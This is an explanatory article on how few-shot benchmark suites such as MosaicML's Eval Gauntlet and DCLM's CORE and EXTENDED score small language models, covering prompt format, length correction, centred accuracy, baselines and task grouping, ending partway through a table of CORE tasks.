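# Choosing and grouping few-shot benchmarks for small language models

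## How a small language model is scored on a few-shot suite

A few-shot benchmark suite is a collection of short tests for language models in which a few solved examples precede each question. Developers use these suites to compare finished models, track a model during training, and decide which of several training datasets works best. A suite gives one score per test and usually an average across all tests, which is the number people quote. Here, a small model has roughly 100 million to 9 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

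A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Most of the small models that developers compare this way are base models, trained only to predict text and not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions. Given a bare question, a base model may well continue with another question, since lists of questions are common on the web. Putting solved examples first helps avoid this. After five questions with answers, the most likely continuation of a sixth question is an answer in the same style. The practice spread with GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) regard it as an effective way to convey almost any task in *OLMES*, their proposed standard for testing base models. The number of solved examples is the shot count, and zero-shot means there are none.

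### Assembling the prompt

MosaicML's *Source code for composer.datasets.in_context_learning_evaluation*, the software behind the Eval Gauntlet (a suite of tasks grouped by ability), assembles the parts of a prompt in a fixed order. An optional instruction, such as a request to translate English into French, comes first and appears only once. The solved examples follow. Each has a prefix such as "Question:", the question, a separator such as a line break and "A:", and the correct answer. A second separator, often another line break, divides one example from the next. The test question comes last, with the same prefix and separator but no answer, so the answer must begin at the next token.

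For each test question, MosaicML's code draws a new random set of solved examples from the same dataset, excluding the question itself. A fixed random seed makes the draws repeatable. nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source code for training small language models, works in much the same way. Gu and colleagues prefer five examples per task, picked by hand from the training part of the dataset, partly so that the correct answers do not cluster on one letter. Drawing new examples for each question keeps one unusually good or bad set from affecting the whole test, whereas a fixed set affects every question but lets someone check it for errors.

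Two smaller details can change a score unnoticed. When a prompt is longer than the model can take in, both programs cut it from the left, so the instruction and the earliest examples are lost first. A ten-shot test with long passages can be left with six or seven examples and part of another. The other detail is a stray space at the end of the prompt. Many tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, store a word together with the space before it, and a trailing space leads to degenerate output, so MosaicML's code strips it.

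### Choosing among continuations

In a multiple-choice task, the software scores several possible continuations of one context and takes the most likely as the model's answer. In HellaSwag, a common example, each item describes an event and offers four endings. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "A woman sits at a piano", for which the right ending is "She sets her fingers on the keys." A machine wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept the ones that other models could not distinguish from real ones. People got more than 95% of the items right, while the best models of 2019 got less than 48%.

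The four endings never appear side by side in the prompt. The software builds four texts, each consisting of the same prompt and one ending, and runs each of them through the model. A single run gives the probability of every token in the text, given all the tokens before it. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, a paper on the evaluation software of the research group EleutherAI, set out the arithmetic. The prompt's own tokens do not count. For the tokens of the ending, the software adds up the logarithms of the probabilities:

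log P(ending | prompt) = log p(token 1 | prompt) + log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + ...

Each term in this sum is zero or negative, so adding a token can never raise the total, and shorter endings have an advantage unrelated to their meaning. Suppose one ending has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.2, and another has five tokens, each with a probability of 0.4. The first ending has a total probability of 0.04 and the second about 0.01, so the shorter ending scores higher even though each token of the longer one is twice as probable.

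Gu and colleagues list four ways of dealing with length:

- leave the sum as it is;
- divide it by the number of tokens in the answer;
- divide it by the number of characters;
- subtract the log-probability of the same answer after a bare "Answer:" with no question before it.

The last of these, a form of pointwise mutual information, corrects for how common an answer is as well as for its length. Some answers are common words that would be fairly probable after any text, and the subtraction leaves only what the question adds. MosaicML's code and nanochat both divide by the number of tokens and pick the continuation with the lowest average loss, where the loss is the negative logarithm of a token's probability. Dividing by characters, or by bytes as Biderman and colleagues do, makes the divisor independent of how a particular model's tokeniser splits the answer.

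No one rule suits every task. When Gu and colleagues tested all four on 15 base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, every model scored best on HellaSwag with division by characters and best on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, with mutual information. A suite that uses one rule throughout therefore understates how well its models do on some tasks. Under any of the rules, an item is correct if the right ending scores highest, regardless of the margin.

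### Predicting an exact continuation

A language-modelling task offers no answer options. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) collects narrative passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. In one passage, a couple talk about how frightened they were of losing a baby they had not planned. In the final sentence, one of them asks whether the speaker could really want the other to have a ___, and the missing word is "miscarriage". Dozens of nouns would fit that sentence on its own.

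To score an item, the software appends the correct word to the passage and runs the text through the model once. The item counts as correct only if each token of the word was the most probable one in the model's entire vocabulary at its position. This gives the same result as having the model generate the word by always taking the most probable token, but it takes less compute because one run checks every position.

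Scores here are not corrected for length, so longer words are harder. A model with an 80% chance of getting each token right would get a three-token word right about half the time. A good synonym counts as wrong. Random guessing scores almost nothing because a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so any score clearly above zero reflects something the model has learned. None of the models that Paperno and colleagues tested in 2016 reached 1%.

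### Choosing among contexts

A schema task reverses multiple choice by fixing the continuation and testing which of several contexts makes it most likely. The name comes from the Winograd schema. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words and contain an ambiguous pronoun whose meaning differs between them. *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018) gives the example "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where "it" is the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" becomes the suitcase.

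MosaicML's software scores Winograd schemas by replacing the pronoun with each candidate. For "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", this produces one context ending in "because the trophy" and another ending in "because the suitcase". The software computes the probability of "is too big" after each context and chooses the candidate that makes those words more probable. Because the scored words are the same in both cases, the scores need no correction for length.

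Trinh and Le also tried scoring the whole sentence. That score includes the probability of the name itself, which the model assigns before it reaches the word that decides the answer. In their item about a drain clogged with hair, either the drain or the hair "has to be cleaned". Whole-sentence scoring chose the wrong one, and partial scoring, which counts only the words after the name, chose the right one. The case for partial scoring rests mostly on this reasoning about which words should count, because the overall results are less impressive. On 273 Winograd questions, partial scoring raised one of their models from 53.8% to 56.4%, a difference of seven questions, and left another at 51.3%. On a separate set of 60 pronoun questions, whole-sentence scoring did better, which they attributed to the small size of the set.

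The solved examples in a schema task look odd next to those of the other types. Each is an ordinary sentence, made by joining the correct context to its continuation, and nothing in the prompt shows that there was a choice to make.

Some suites include a fourth type, free generation. The model writes text until it reaches a stopping point, and the software compares the result with a list of accepted answers. This is closest to how people use language models, but a correct answer can take many forms, and string matching misses some of them. Free generation is also hard for small base models. Gu and colleagues note that for these models, and early in training, such tasks tend to give less useful signals than multiple choice, which is one reason most tasks in the suites are multiple choice.

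### One question in two formats

HellaSwag's endings are written as continuations, whereas an exam question normally shows the test-taker the options. An exam question can be given to a language model in two ways. Gu and colleagues show both with a grade-school science question from the ARC-Easy dataset: "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?"

| | Cloze format | Letter format |
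|---|---|---|
| Text after the question | "Answer:" | the lines "A. basalt", "B. iron", "C. magma" and "D. quartz", then "Answer:" |
| Continuations scored | "basalt", "iron", "magma", "quartz" | "A", "B", "C", "D" |
| Length correction | usually necessary | unnecessary, as each letter is one token |
| Correct if the likeliest is | "iron" | "B" |

In the cloze format, the prompt omits the options, and the software scores the full text of each option. In the letter format, the prompt lists the options, and the software scores only their letters. Biderman and colleagues also describe a hybrid, which lists the options and scores their full text.

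The letter format is how people take exams, and it can handle an option such as "none of the above", which makes no sense in the cloze format because the model doesn't see the other options. But the letter format requires the model to connect a letter with the text beside it, which models learn slowly from plain text prediction. The cloze format doesn't require this skill, and small base models generally still depend on it. It was introduced with GPT-3, whose developers found that the model performed much better with it. The choice of format can change a score a great deal, so "accuracy on ARC-Easy" is hard to interpret without knowing which format was used.

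### Centred accuracy

Guessing at random gives about 0.25 on a task with four options and 0.5 on a task with two. On LAMBADA it gives practically 0. This chance level is the task's random baseline, and centred accuracy rescales the score around it:

centred accuracy = (accuracy - baseline) / (1 - baseline)

According to the nanochat documentation, 0 on this scale is random guessing and 1 is a perfect score. A model with an accuracy of 0.60 on a four-option task gets (0.60 - 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.467. A model with an accuracy of 0.65 on a two-option task gets (0.65 - 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.30. The second model's accuracy is higher, but it covers less of the distance between guessing and a perfect score.

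The same reversal occurs in practice. *Base model evaluation* (sampathchanda, 2025), published by a Hugging Face user in October 2025, reports results for a nanochat model with about 560 million parameters. The model's centred score is 0.54 on ARC-Easy, which has four options, and 0.38 on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical knowledge. Undoing the rescaling gives raw accuracies of about 0.65 and 0.69, which would make PIQA look like the better result. The reversal is stronger between HellaSwag and Winogrande, a larger two-option relative of the Winograd schemas. Raw accuracy is about 0.44 on HellaSwag and 0.53 on Winogrande, but the centred scores are 0.26 and 0.05, because the model's Winogrande accuracy is barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

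Averaging raw scores can also put two models in the wrong order. Consider two invented models and a suite of two tasks:

| | Four-option task | Two-option task | Raw average | Centred average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.625 | 0.383 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.635 | 0.370 |

Model B leads on the raw average, but Model A leads once both scores are centred. The order changes because centring divides each task's score by an amount that depends on the task's baseline. Subtracting the baseline has no effect on the order, since it takes the same amount from both models. After the division, one point of raw accuracy becomes two points on a two-option task and 1.33 points on a four-option task, and stays one point on a language-modelling task. Centring therefore weights some tasks more than others, and it enlarges the random variation on two-option tasks along with the real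 differences. It is still the better default, because the raw average of a model that only guesses depends on the mix of tasks. That average would be 0.25 on a suite with one task of each of these three kinds.

The choice of baseline sometimes matters. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, sampathchanda's model has a centred score of -0.52. The suite sets the baseline at 0.62, roughly what a model would score by always answering yes, so the model's raw accuracy was about 0.42. With a baseline of 0.5, the same centred score would mean that it got only 24% of the questions right, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The model's CORE score, an average of centred accuracy over 22 tasks, was 0.198, which is 0.024 lower than if it had answered yes to every BoolQ question.

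### Why small models are hard to test

Researchers wrote many of the popular tests to challenge the best systems of their day, and small models often score near the bottom. Databricks trained five models of 3 billion parameters on increasing amounts of text. On some well-known benchmarks, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, none of the models did better than random guessing, and training on more text did not reliably improve their scores.

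Smaller models do worse. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer*, trained a series of models with 127 million parameters to study a design that passes text through the same layers several times. Excluding one failed run, the models scored between 26% and 28% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%, and between 22% and 25% on ARC-Challenge, the harder companion of ARC-Easy. The model from the failed run could barely predict text, yet it scored 23.8% on ARC-Challenge, higher than eight of the eleven other models. At this size, ARC-Challenge did not distinguish the failed model from the working ones, but LAMBADA did, with the failed model scoring 0.12% and the others between 12% and 21%.

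Averaging scores across tasks does not remove the effect of lucky guesses, because a task on which every model is guessing adds only chance variation to the average. Small models' averages are also low enough for this variation to matter. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has a CORE score of 0.2565, according to a post by Karpathy that Willison (2026) reproduced. That is about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and developers of small models still use it as a target.

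A model that scores at chance may still have learned something. Training may raise the probability of the right ending from 0.05 to 0.20, but accuracy will not change if a wrong ending is still at 0.30. The Eval Gauntlet addresses these problems by using many tasks and grouping them by ability, which also shows what a model is good at. CORE uses a short list of tasks whose scores are already steady at small scale. Other researchers want to measure the signal and noise of each task before relying on it, and to score the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

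## The case for a broad suite grouped by ability

The case for a broad suite is that a model's score should cover everything people want from it, including what it does badly now. People who train a small base model usually hope that it will know facts, follow a passage, reason about everyday situations, do some arithmetic and perhaps write code. If developers choose training data by an average that omits one of these abilities, they have no reason to improve it and may weaken it for gains elsewhere without noticing.

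In *Does your data spark joy?* (2024), Blakeney, Paul and colleagues give an example of what a narrow suite can miss. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, then repeated the last fifth of training with a mix that replaced most of the bulk web text with code and specialised sources. The new mix raised MMLU from 35.7% to 42.6%, GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, from 14.7% to 23.0%, and HumanEval, which runs short programs the model writes, from 17.2% to 23.4%. The average over four language tasks, including HellaSwag and LAMBADA, fell from 61.5 to 60.1, so a developer who tested only on those four would have rejected the new mix.

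The same four tasks also showed little of the benefit of longer training. Blakeney and colleagues compared a model trained on half a trillion tokens with the one trained on a trillion. The language average rose only from 61.47 to 61.52, while reading comprehension rose from 29.4 to 37.0 and MMLU went from chance to 35.7%. However, this evidence comes from the upper end of the small range. The researchers chose that amount of training so that the model would do better than chance on tasks like MMLU, and a model a tenth of the size might not have improved on them.

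A developer could run many tasks and still publish only one average. *Eureka* (2024), an evaluation framework from Microsoft, argues against single-score reporting for large models because researchers still know too little about when and how models fail at a given ability. The same reasoning applies to small models. DataComp for Language Models (DCLM), a 2024 benchmark for comparing training datasets, has a suite of 53 tasks based on the Eval Gauntlet's software. Its CORE score averages 22 of them, and its EXTENDED score averages all 53. A dataset page on Hugging Face reproduces DCLM's scoring code with results for OLMo-1B, a model of about a billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. The model's CORE score is 0.277, but its category means, over the CORE tasks plus MMLU, range from 0.43 for language understanding to 0.03 for reading comprehension, with 0.32 for world knowledge and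 0.21 for both commonsense and symbolic problem solving.

The last figure comes from OLMo-1B getting none of the 10,570 questions right on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, and 3% right on CoQA, a similar conversational test. sampathchanda's nanochat model, about half the size, scores 24% and 21% on the same tasks. OLMo-1B can evidently follow a text, since it predicts the last word of 61% of LAMBADA's passages. A fault in the prompts or answer matching therefore seems likelier than an inability to read, and the category score shows where to look for the fault.

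### The Gauntlet's categories and versions

Version 0.3 of the Gauntlet has six categories, which Blakeney and colleagues define by what they measure:

- world knowledge is factual knowledge across many subjects;
- commonsense reasoning concerns everyday objects and how they behave;
- language understanding concerns the structure and properties of language;
- symbolic problem solving covers arithmetic, algebra, logic and algorithms;
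- reading comprehension means answering from a given passage;
- programming means writing code from a description.

The table shows typical tasks, with their shot counts in Gauntlet v0.3 and in DCLM's suite. The DCLM shot counts and the task types come from the suite's metadata on Hugging Face, *nanochat / eval_bundle / eval_meta_data.csv*.

| Category | Task | What the model does | Task type | Shots, Gauntlet | Shots, DCLM |
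|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | Jeopardy | answers quiz questions | language modelling | 3 | 10 |
| World knowledge | ARC-Easy | answers school science questions | multiple choice | 3 | 10 |
| World knowledge | MMLU | answers exam questions | multiple choice | 5 | 0 and 5 |
| Commonsense | COPA | picks the likelier cause or effect | multiple choice | 0 | 0 |
| Commonsense | PIQA | solves everyday physical problems | multiple choice | 10 | 10 |
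| Language understanding | LAMBADA | predicts a passage's last word | language modelling | 0 | 0 |
| Language understanding | HellaSwag | picks how an event continues | multiple choice | 0 | 0 and 10 |
| Language understanding | Winogrande | settles an ambiguous reference | schema | 5 | 0 |
| Symbolic | Dyck languages | closes open brackets in order | language modelling | 5 | 10 |
| Symbolic | GSM8K | solves maths word problems | free generation | 8 | 3 |
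| Reading | SQuAD | finds an answer in a passage | language modelling | 3 | 10 |
| Reading | BoolQ | answers yes or no about a passage | multiple choice | 0 | 10 |
| Programming | HumanEval | writes a function | code, which software runs | 0 | not in the suite |

Two suites with the same category names can therefore give the same task quite different prompts.

The Gauntlet's contents have also changed. According to the release notes in MosaicML's *LLM Foundry v0.8.0*, the developers added many tasks in version 0.1, including a safety category and chain-of-thought tasks, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. In version 0.2, they dropped some badly behaved tasks after a calibration experiment, and in version 0.3 they fixed the chain-of-thought tasks. In the release that contained version 0.2, MosaicML also corrected the stored positions of the right answers in SIQA,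 a test of social situations, so scores from before and after that correction are not comparable.

Programming joined the other categories later. Older release notes on the site of the software security company Safety show that HumanEval was added first, followed by easier versions for comparing smaller models. The category proved hard to maintain, and LLM Foundry v0.8.0 removed the component that evaluates code, so users of that release can no longer use it to run the programming tasks. Sources also disagree on the total number of tasks. Databricks, MosaicML's parent company, counts 39, while Blakeney and colleagues give 35 for version 0.3 but list 32. A quoted Gauntlet average should therefore include the version and task list.

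### Tasks that fit more than one category

The tasks don't divide as cleanly as the category names suggest. PubMedQA, one of DCLM's reading tasks, gives the model a medical document and a question to answer with yes, no or maybe. The answer depends on the document, but a model will struggle to read it without medical vocabulary, and one with enough medical knowledge may answer without using the document. StrategyQA, a commonsense task, includes questions such as whether fish can get tonsillitis, which depends on a fact about fish anatomy. ARC and OpenBookQA both consist largely of science questions, but the suite puts ARC under world knowledge and OpenBookQA under commonsense.

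Language understanding is the loosest of the groups. HellaSwag's endings are mostly grammatical, so choosing the right one requires a sense of how events unfold. Trinh and Le treated Winograd schemas as a test of commonsense reasoning and said so in their title, but both suites list them under language.

How benchmarks are grouped can change a model's profile considerably. Moving both versions of HellaSwag from language understanding to commonsense would raise OLMo-1B's commonsense score from 0.21 to 0.32 and lower its language score from 0.43 to 0.37, even though the model's answers would be the same.

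An experiment by Blakeney and colleagues is another reason to be cautious about the labels. They applied the new data mix to the last tenth of training, once with its maths datasets and once without. Leaving out the maths lowered the symbolic problem solving score by less than 3 points, from 19.6 to 16.8, but lowered reading comprehension by 17 points, from 43.4 to 26.5. Blakeney and colleagues conclude that the maths data supplied most of the model's mathematical knowledge and reasoning, but this does not explain why reading suffered most. Half of the listed reading tasks are multiple-choice sections of the LSAT and SAT, which are American admission tests. MMLU, another multiple-choice exam, also fell by 13 points. The model may have lost some general skill with exam questions, which lowered its reading score.

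Categories are still useful for finding where two models differ. Explaining the difference requires the individual task scores.

### From task scores to one number

The Gauntlet produces its overall score in two steps. In the copy of its code on Hugging Face, the software first centres each task's accuracy and takes a weighted mean within each category:

category score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + ...) / (w₁ + w₂ + ...)

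Here s is a task's centred accuracy and w is its weight, which the user can set to 1 for every task (the default), the number of questions in the task, or the base-2 logarithm of that number. The category scores are then combined by taking their plain mean.

DCLM's symbolic category, with 15 tasks of very different sizes, shows how far the three options diverge. Its largest task is a set of elementary maths questions, and its smallest asks the model to repeat words in a prescribed pattern. The percentages are each task's share of the category score:

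| Task | Questions | Equal weights | Weights by size | Weights by log of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 38,160 | 6.7% | 76% | 10.7% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 6.7% | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| Repeat-copy logic | 32 | 6.7% | 0.06% | 3.5% |

The statistical argument for weighting by size is that a score from more questions is less subject to luck. But the size of a dataset often reflects how easily its makers could produce questions, and weighting by size here would reduce a category of 15 tasks to little more than one. Equal weights give small tasks too much influence. OLMo-1B and sampathchanda's model both scored 0.031 on repeat-copy logic, which is one correct answer out of 32. That answer added 0.0014 to each model's CORE score, more than 200 times what one correct answer on HellaSwag adds. Weighting by the logarithm of size is a compromise in which the largest task counts about three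 times as much as the smallest, so tiny tasks lose some influence and no task dominates.

The second step, averaging by category, matters as much as the weights. DCLM's code reports category means too, but CORE and EXTENDED are plain means over tasks. A task mean gives a category influence in proportion to the number of tasks in it, whereas a category mean gives every category the same influence. Consider two invented models on a suite with two knowledge tasks and eight symbolic tasks, where each model scores the same on every task within a category:

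| | Knowledge (2 tasks) | Symbolic (8 tasks) | Task mean | Category mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

In a suite of two knowledge tasks and eight symbolic tasks, Model A averages 0.50 on knowledge and 0.10 on symbolic problems, while Model B averages 0.30 and 0.20. A's task mean is (2 × 0.50 + 8 × 0.10) / 10 = 0.18, below B's 0.22, but its category mean is (0.50 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.30, above B's 0.25. The ranking changes because A comes out ahead only when knowledge carries more than a third of the weight, and knowledge gets a fifth of the weight in the task mean but half in the category mean.

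A task mean depends on how many tests of each kind happen to be available. Adding five arithmetic tests gives arithmetic more weight without anyone having decided to. A category mean avoids this but depends on how tests are assigned to categories. Moving HellaSwag to the commonsense category would raise OLMo-1B's category mean from 0.238 to 0.249 and leave its task mean at 0.266.

Very small categories are the main weakness of the Gauntlet's method. HumanEval is the only programming task in version 0.3, so it makes up a sixth of the overall score. Blakeney and colleagues report an average of 39.3 for their model with the new data mix and 37.0 for Meta's Llama-2 7B. HumanEval accounts for 1.6 points of that 2.3-point lead, and the average lead across the other five categories would be 0.8. The method also affects which training duration for the new mix looks best. Using the mix for the last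 30% of training gave a higher average than using it for the last 10% (38.9 versus 38.5), but that advantage would disappear if each of the 32 listed tasks counted equally.

When one task in a category has no result, the Gauntlet's code logs a warning, removes the whole category and averages the remaining categories. The resulting number looks like any other Gauntlet average but covers fewer abilities. DCLM's code gives no EXTENDED score unless all 53 results are present.

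### What counts as zero

A suite can set a task's baseline at the score from guessing uniformly at random or the score from always giving the most common answer. The two are close for most tasks, but on BoolQ they are 0.50 and 0.62, and the metadata lists 0.62.

OLMo-1B answers 63.7% of BoolQ's questions correctly. Its centred score is 0.045 against a baseline of 0.62, and would be 0.274 against a baseline of 0.50. The lower score is fairer, because a model that always answered yes would do almost as well as OLMo-1B.

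However, the higher baseline magnifies differences in accuracy. Because of the division in centring, one point of raw accuracy on BoolQ becomes 2.6 centred points, more than on any other task in the suite. A model that always answers no gets about 38% right and a centred score of -0.63, while one that always answers yes scores 0. Switching between these strategies changes CORE by 0.029, though neither requires any reading. The -0.52 of sampathchanda's model is close to the score for always answering no, so it may reflect a preference for that answer more than poor comprehension.

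Baselines can also differ between copies of the same suite. On CommonsenseQA, OLMo-1B's raw accuracy is 0.196 and its centred score is -0.347, which implies a baseline of 0.403. Random guessing would not give that baseline for any whole number of answer options, and nanochat's metadata lists 0.20. The two sources also disagree on two other CORE tasks, language identification (0.25 against 0.091) and a set of LSAT logic puzzles (0.25 against 0.20). Rescaling OLMo-1B's answers with nanochat's baselines raises its CORE score from 0.277 to 0.303. That increase is larger than the 0.020 gap between OLMo-1B's lower score and the 0.2565 that Willison quotes for GPT-2.

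A baseline of zero can be too low. The suite gives every language-modelling task a baseline of 0, which suits LAMBADA, where any word in the language might be the answer. But in CORE's computer-science task, some questions ask for the length of the longest sequence that two strings share, and others ask whether a string of brackets is balanced. After ten solved examples, a model can learn which few answers are possible and guess among them. Part of OLMo-1B's score of 0.476 on this task is probably luck, but with a baseline of 0, all of it counts as ability.

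Neither the Gauntlet's code nor DCLM's cuts negative scores off at zero. A cutoff would reflect the idea that no model can have less than no ability, and it would stop an answer bias on one task, such as BoolQ, from dragging down the whole average. But it would also reward guessing. On a two-option task with n questions, a guessing model's centred score varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Replacing negative scores with 0 raises the expected score from 0 to about 0.4/√n. COPA has 100 questions, so a model that knows nothing would get about 0.04 on average. Keeping the negative scores lets good and bad luck cancel across tasks. A task as far below zero as BoolQ is better inspected separately.

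### What EXTENDED adds to CORE

EXTENDED contains CORE's 22 tasks and 31 others, with the additions spread unevenly:

| Category | In CORE | Added | What the additions test |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 4 | 6 | MMLU twice, expert science questions twice, trivia, common misconceptions |
| Language understanding | 6 | 2 | translation to or from an invented language, sentences with made-up words |
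| Commonsense | 4 | 4 | social situations, short stories, shared concepts, StrategyQA |
| Symbolic problem solving | 5 | 10 | arithmetic, maths word problems, logical deduction |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | 5 | medical abstracts, fables, LSAT and SAT passages |
| Safety | 0 | 4 | stereotypes, pronouns and occupations, recognition of private data |

The largest change is in mathematics. CORE's symbolic tasks cover brackets, word patterns, newly defined operators, algorithms and logic puzzles, but no ordinary sums or word problems. EXTENDED adds two sets of simple arithmetic, one with spaces between the symbols and one without, and six sets of maths problems. Four of the six, including GSM8K, require the model to write out its reasoning. Symbolic problem solving rises from 23% of the tasks to 28%, while language understanding falls from 27% to 15%. EXTENDED is therefore harder as well as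 longer, and a model can improve on CORE without improving much on EXTENDED.

Some of the extra breadth is repetition. MMLU appears twice, once with no solved examples and once with five. GPQA, a set of expert science questions, also appears twice, once with all 448 questions and once with a subset of 198. Since every task has equal weight, each of these datasets has about twice the influence of a dataset that appears once. CORE also includes HellaSwag twice.

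EXTENDED does not test code writing. mlfoundations, the research group behind DCLM, has HumanEval and several simplified versions of it in the programming folder of *downstream_validation*, but none of these is among the 53 tasks in the metadata. A developer who cares about programming therefore has to test it separately, whichever of DCLM's averages they use.

A broader suite also takes more computing time. According to the metadata, CORE has about 92,000 questions and EXTENDED has about 240,000, nearly a quarter of them in one test of social stereotypes. Running that many questions is tolerable when evaluating a finished model but burdensome when a developer wants a score every few hours during training.

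### Whether tasks at chance belong in the suite

The Gauntlet includes tasks on which a small model can only guess, such as MMLU or the LSAT. Databricks acknowledges that such tasks tend to add noise to the overall score and recommends caution in using them for small models, but it kept them because they measure things its researchers want to improve, "in particular math and MMLU". It removed tasks on which more training failed to bring steady gains or even lowered the scores, since those could lead a researcher to choose the worse of two models.

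The noise from the remaining tasks depends on their type and size. Arithmetic and GSM8K add hardly any, because the model must produce the answer and one without the ability scores close to 0 every time. Multiple-choice tasks add more, because a model can guess correctly, but the noise shrinks as the number of questions grows. A model that guesses independently on MMLU's 14,042 questions will usually land within 0.01 of a centred score of 0, which has a negligible effect on EXTENDED after division by 53. The two pronoun tests in the safety category have only 60 questions each, and guessing there typically moves a task's score by 0.13 and EXTENDED by about 0.002. A shift in a model's preference for a particular answer can move a score further than random guessing does, as BoolQ shows.

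Dilution is the larger drawback. Suppose one model leads another by 0.05 on CORE and both score the same on the other 31 tasks. The lead on EXTENDED is then 0.05 × 22/53, or about 0.02. The models differ as much as before, but the gap in the score people compare is less than half as large, and some random variation from the other tasks remains.

The Gauntlet team keeps these tasks because of what it values, but that doesn't make a chance-level score informative. Its reason is most persuasive for developers who plan to train larger models or train for longer, because they will need the same tasks once the scores begin to move. Category scores let them keep maths in the suite without obscuring progress elsewhere, since they can track the symbolic score separately and disregard it while it stays near zero. However, someone has to read five or six numbers for each model. If a developer ranks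 a hundred small training runs by a single average, the chance-level tasks still dilute the differences between runs.

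## The case for a small core of steady tasks

A developer who trains a hundred small models to choose between datasets needs a score that rises when a model improves and otherwise stays steady. A task on which every model guesses does not help with the choice, however important its subject, and a task with noisy scores can favour the wrong dataset. The case for a small core is that decisions about small models should rest only on tasks that respond to real improvement at that size, leaving other tasks until the models are larger.

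*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced DCLM, shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. It compares models of 1.4 billion parameters trained on several collections of web text. The model trained on C4, an older collection, scored 23.7 on CORE (multiplied by 100), and the model trained on an early version of the paper's own DCLM-Baseline scored 31.1. Their EXTENDED scores were 12.5 and 16.0. Since EXTENDED includes the CORE tasks, subtraction gives the average on the other 31 tasks, which is about 4.6 for C4 and 5.3 for DCLM-Baseline. The better dataset therefore raised the average by 7.4 points on CORE but by only about 0.7 on the other tasks.

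CORE also falls when a model gets worse. Fu and colleagues trained 318-million-parameter models of the older looped design, with three, six and nine passes through the layers. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose from 43 to 51, then 3,872. CORE fell from 16.1 to 11.4, then -2.2. The fall between three and six passes is the more useful evidence, because CORE fell even though the six-pass model still worked. But each figure comes from a single training run.

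### Sorting tasks by training compute

To find tasks that respond to improvement, a developer first needs an independent way to judge which models are better. Databricks used scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more parameters and more training text. It trusted these laws more than any single benchmark, so if a model with more training scored lower on a benchmark, Databricks counted this as evidence against the benchmark.

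The researchers trained five 3-billion-parameter models on between 20 and 500 tokens per parameter, or about 60 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. They then looked for benchmarks whose scores rose with each increase in training tokens.

Databricks puts the training compute at 2.1 × 10²² to 5.4 × 10²³ operations, which looks about twenty times too high. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, which Li and colleagues also use, gives 1.1 × 10²¹ to 2.7 × 10²². The order of the five models is the same either way, but the published range could badly mislead a developer who uses it to judge whether the results apply to another model.

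The benchmarks fell into four groups:

| Behaviour across the five models | What Databricks did |
|---|---|
| Scores rise with training at every shot count | kept the benchmark |
| Scores rise with training at some shot counts only | kept it and fixed the shot count that followed compute best |
| Scores do not rise steadily, or even fall | removed it |
| Scores are no better than guessing | kept it, with a warning |

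StrategyQA, one of the commonsense tasks, belongs to the group that depends on shot count. Its scores rose with training compute when the model saw no solved examples, but fell when it saw one. A developer who used one example would have concluded that more training made the model worse at this kind of reasoning. DCLM runs StrategyQA with ten examples and leaves it out of CORE.

Databricks suggests three possible faults in the benchmarks it removed. One answer may be more common than the others, so a model's preference for it can look like ability. The same question may recur with small variations, so a long test provides little information. Or experts may disagree about the right answers. Databricks recommends inspecting such benchmarks by hand. BoolQ has the first fault, with more "yes" answers than "no" answers, yet it is one of the CORE tasks.

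Five models are a small sample, but the rule is fairly strict. A task that produced only noise would put five models in the right order once in 120 tries, so in a suite of 39 tasks we would expect fewer than one to pass by luck. Trying several shot counts gives each task more chances to pass, so the tasks that passed at only some of them call for more caution. Databricks also chose its default shot counts using the same five models. Rejecting a good task is probably a more common error than accepting a bad one. If a task's true score rises at each step by twice the standard deviation of its noise, the task will still put all five models in order only about 70% of the time, so some of the benchmarks that failed may have been reasonable.

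### The 22 entries in CORE

Unlike the Gauntlet, CORE leaves out MMLU. The table lists CORE's entries, with the centred scores of sampathchanda's 560-million-parameter nanochat model. The language identification score is calculated from the overall CORE score and the other 21 entries.

| Ability | Entry | Task type | Shots | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | Jeopardy | language modelling | 10 | 0.09 |
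| World knowledge | Wikidata facts | language modelling | 10 | 0.51 |
| World knowledge | ARC-Easy | multiple choice | 10 | 0.54 |
| World knowledge | ARC-Challenge | multiple choice | 10 | 0.12 |
| Language understanding | LAMBADA | language modelling | 0 | 0.38 |
| Language understanding | HellaSwag | multiple choice | 0 | 0.26 |
| Language understanding | HellaSwag | multiple choice | 10 | 0.26 |
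| Language understanding | Winograd schemas | schema | 0 | 0.28 |
| Language understanding | Winogrande | schema | 0 | 0.05 |
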